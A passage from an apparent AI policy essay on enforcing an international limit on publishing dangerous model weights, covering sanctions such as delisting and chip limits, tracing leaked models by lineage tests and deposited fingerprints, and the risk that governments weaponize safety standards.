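|---|---|---|
| Delisting | Hugging Face, its Chinese counterparts and cloud companies | Models too large for most people to run themselves |
| Trade measures | Governments with large markets | Companies that earn money abroad |
| Chip limits | The few countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment | Countries that cannot make their own |
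| Liability | Courts where the developer has assets | Harm that victims can trace to the release |
| Fines or a ban on further releases | The developer's own government | Any developer within its reach |

A platform could start delisting a model within hours. It would use the original's hash to find and remove it, and run a lineage test on new uploads to catch altered versions. The test is practical at two minutes per model, but staff would need to review the matches.

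**Trade measures** could include tariffs, exclusion from government contracts or a ban on a company's paid services. They would hurt developers that sell abroad, as most large ones hope to. They would also hurt those developers' foreign customers, so governments would hesitate to respond this way to a minor breach.

**Chip limits** would affect a developer's next model but not the one it has already released. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. This ban would put strong pressure on a middle-sized country hoping to profit by staying outside a pact. It would put less pressure on China, which already faces American chip controls and makes some of its own chips.

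An agreement could make liability easier to establish by requiring each member's courts to treat publishing a model without the mandatory test as fault. Victims would then not have to prove negligence separately.

Only a developer's own government can compel it to comply. It would therefore be sensible to make each state responsible for trying to prevent forbidden releases and for punishing them, but not for guaranteeing that none occurs. If a rogue company published a forbidden model and its government fined it and barred it from further releases, the agreement could survive. If the government did nothing for a month, the other members could treat the breach as the state's own.

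A country that never joined has broken no promise, so penalties against it would be hard to justify and would probably make it less willing to join. Members could instead offer it reasons to join, such as supervised access to withheld models. If those offers failed, members could use Belfield's chip agreement to put pressure on it.

### Deciding who is responsible

If an anonymous account released a dangerous model under an unknown name and a lineage test linked it to Kimi K3.1 Pro, investigators would know which model had been altered, but not who altered it. The result would not incriminate Moonshot, because it published the original openly and anyone could have altered it.

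The case is harder if the file matches no public model. It might come from a laboratory's unpublished work, but only that laboratory has the weights needed for a comparison, and it could deny that the file is its own. The best remedy is probably for developers to deposit a fingerprint of each powerful model with an agreed body when they finish training it. The fingerprints that Bin Adil and Aamir use are about 1.5 megabytes and contain only a small sample of the weights, so a developer would reveal little by depositing one. Inspectors would have to make the fingerprint themselves, because a dishonest laboratory could submit a false one. The date of the deposit would also help to show which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's method cannot show this, because it detects that two models are related but not which one descends from the other.

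A match would still not show whether the laboratory had leaked the model on purpose or someone had stolen it. A workable rule would be to presume a breach unless the laboratory had promptly reported a theft.

Governments would also have to accept the evidence. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. The two models scored 0.927 on one measure of similarity, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the web, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat it. The dispute was between two Chinese companies. If the United States accused China on similar evidence, the two governments would need to have agreed beforehand on the method, the threshold and a laboratory in a third country to repeat the test.

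### Trade weapons and outside oversight

Loke and Casper warn that governments that trust each other so little may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards". An American official could set a limit just below the score of the latest Chinese model, or a Chinese official could delay an American model by repeatedly requesting more tests. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, offers the best general reply, which is to require the same tests for every model. Governments could make the tests more credible by fixing the limits before anyone knows which models will fail, and by hiding a model's name from the people who score it.

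Many governments also refuse to let outsiders supervise their laboratories. The annotated treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It acknowledges in *Article VII* that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and would allow less invasive methods at sensitive sites. An agreement limited to published weights largely avoids this problem because militaries do not publish their models. Panda notes that arms control verification ranges from very intrusive inspection to entirely remote monitoring, as with the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. Checks on released models belong at the remote end of this range. Only inspection before release would require a government to admit foreign inspectors, and the government could start by having its own institute test the model and share the scores and the hash.

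Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This lack of precedent is a strong objection to a treaty that halts AI development, but a much weaker one to a limit on publishing models, because a state that withholds a model from the public can still use it.

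Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become feasible only in a crisis, so politics may still delay any agreement until one occurs. Panda advises doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, and the two governments used the results to complete two treaties that had lacked agreement on verification since the 1970s. A joint American and Chinese test of GLM-5.2 could likewise help those governments agree on verification.
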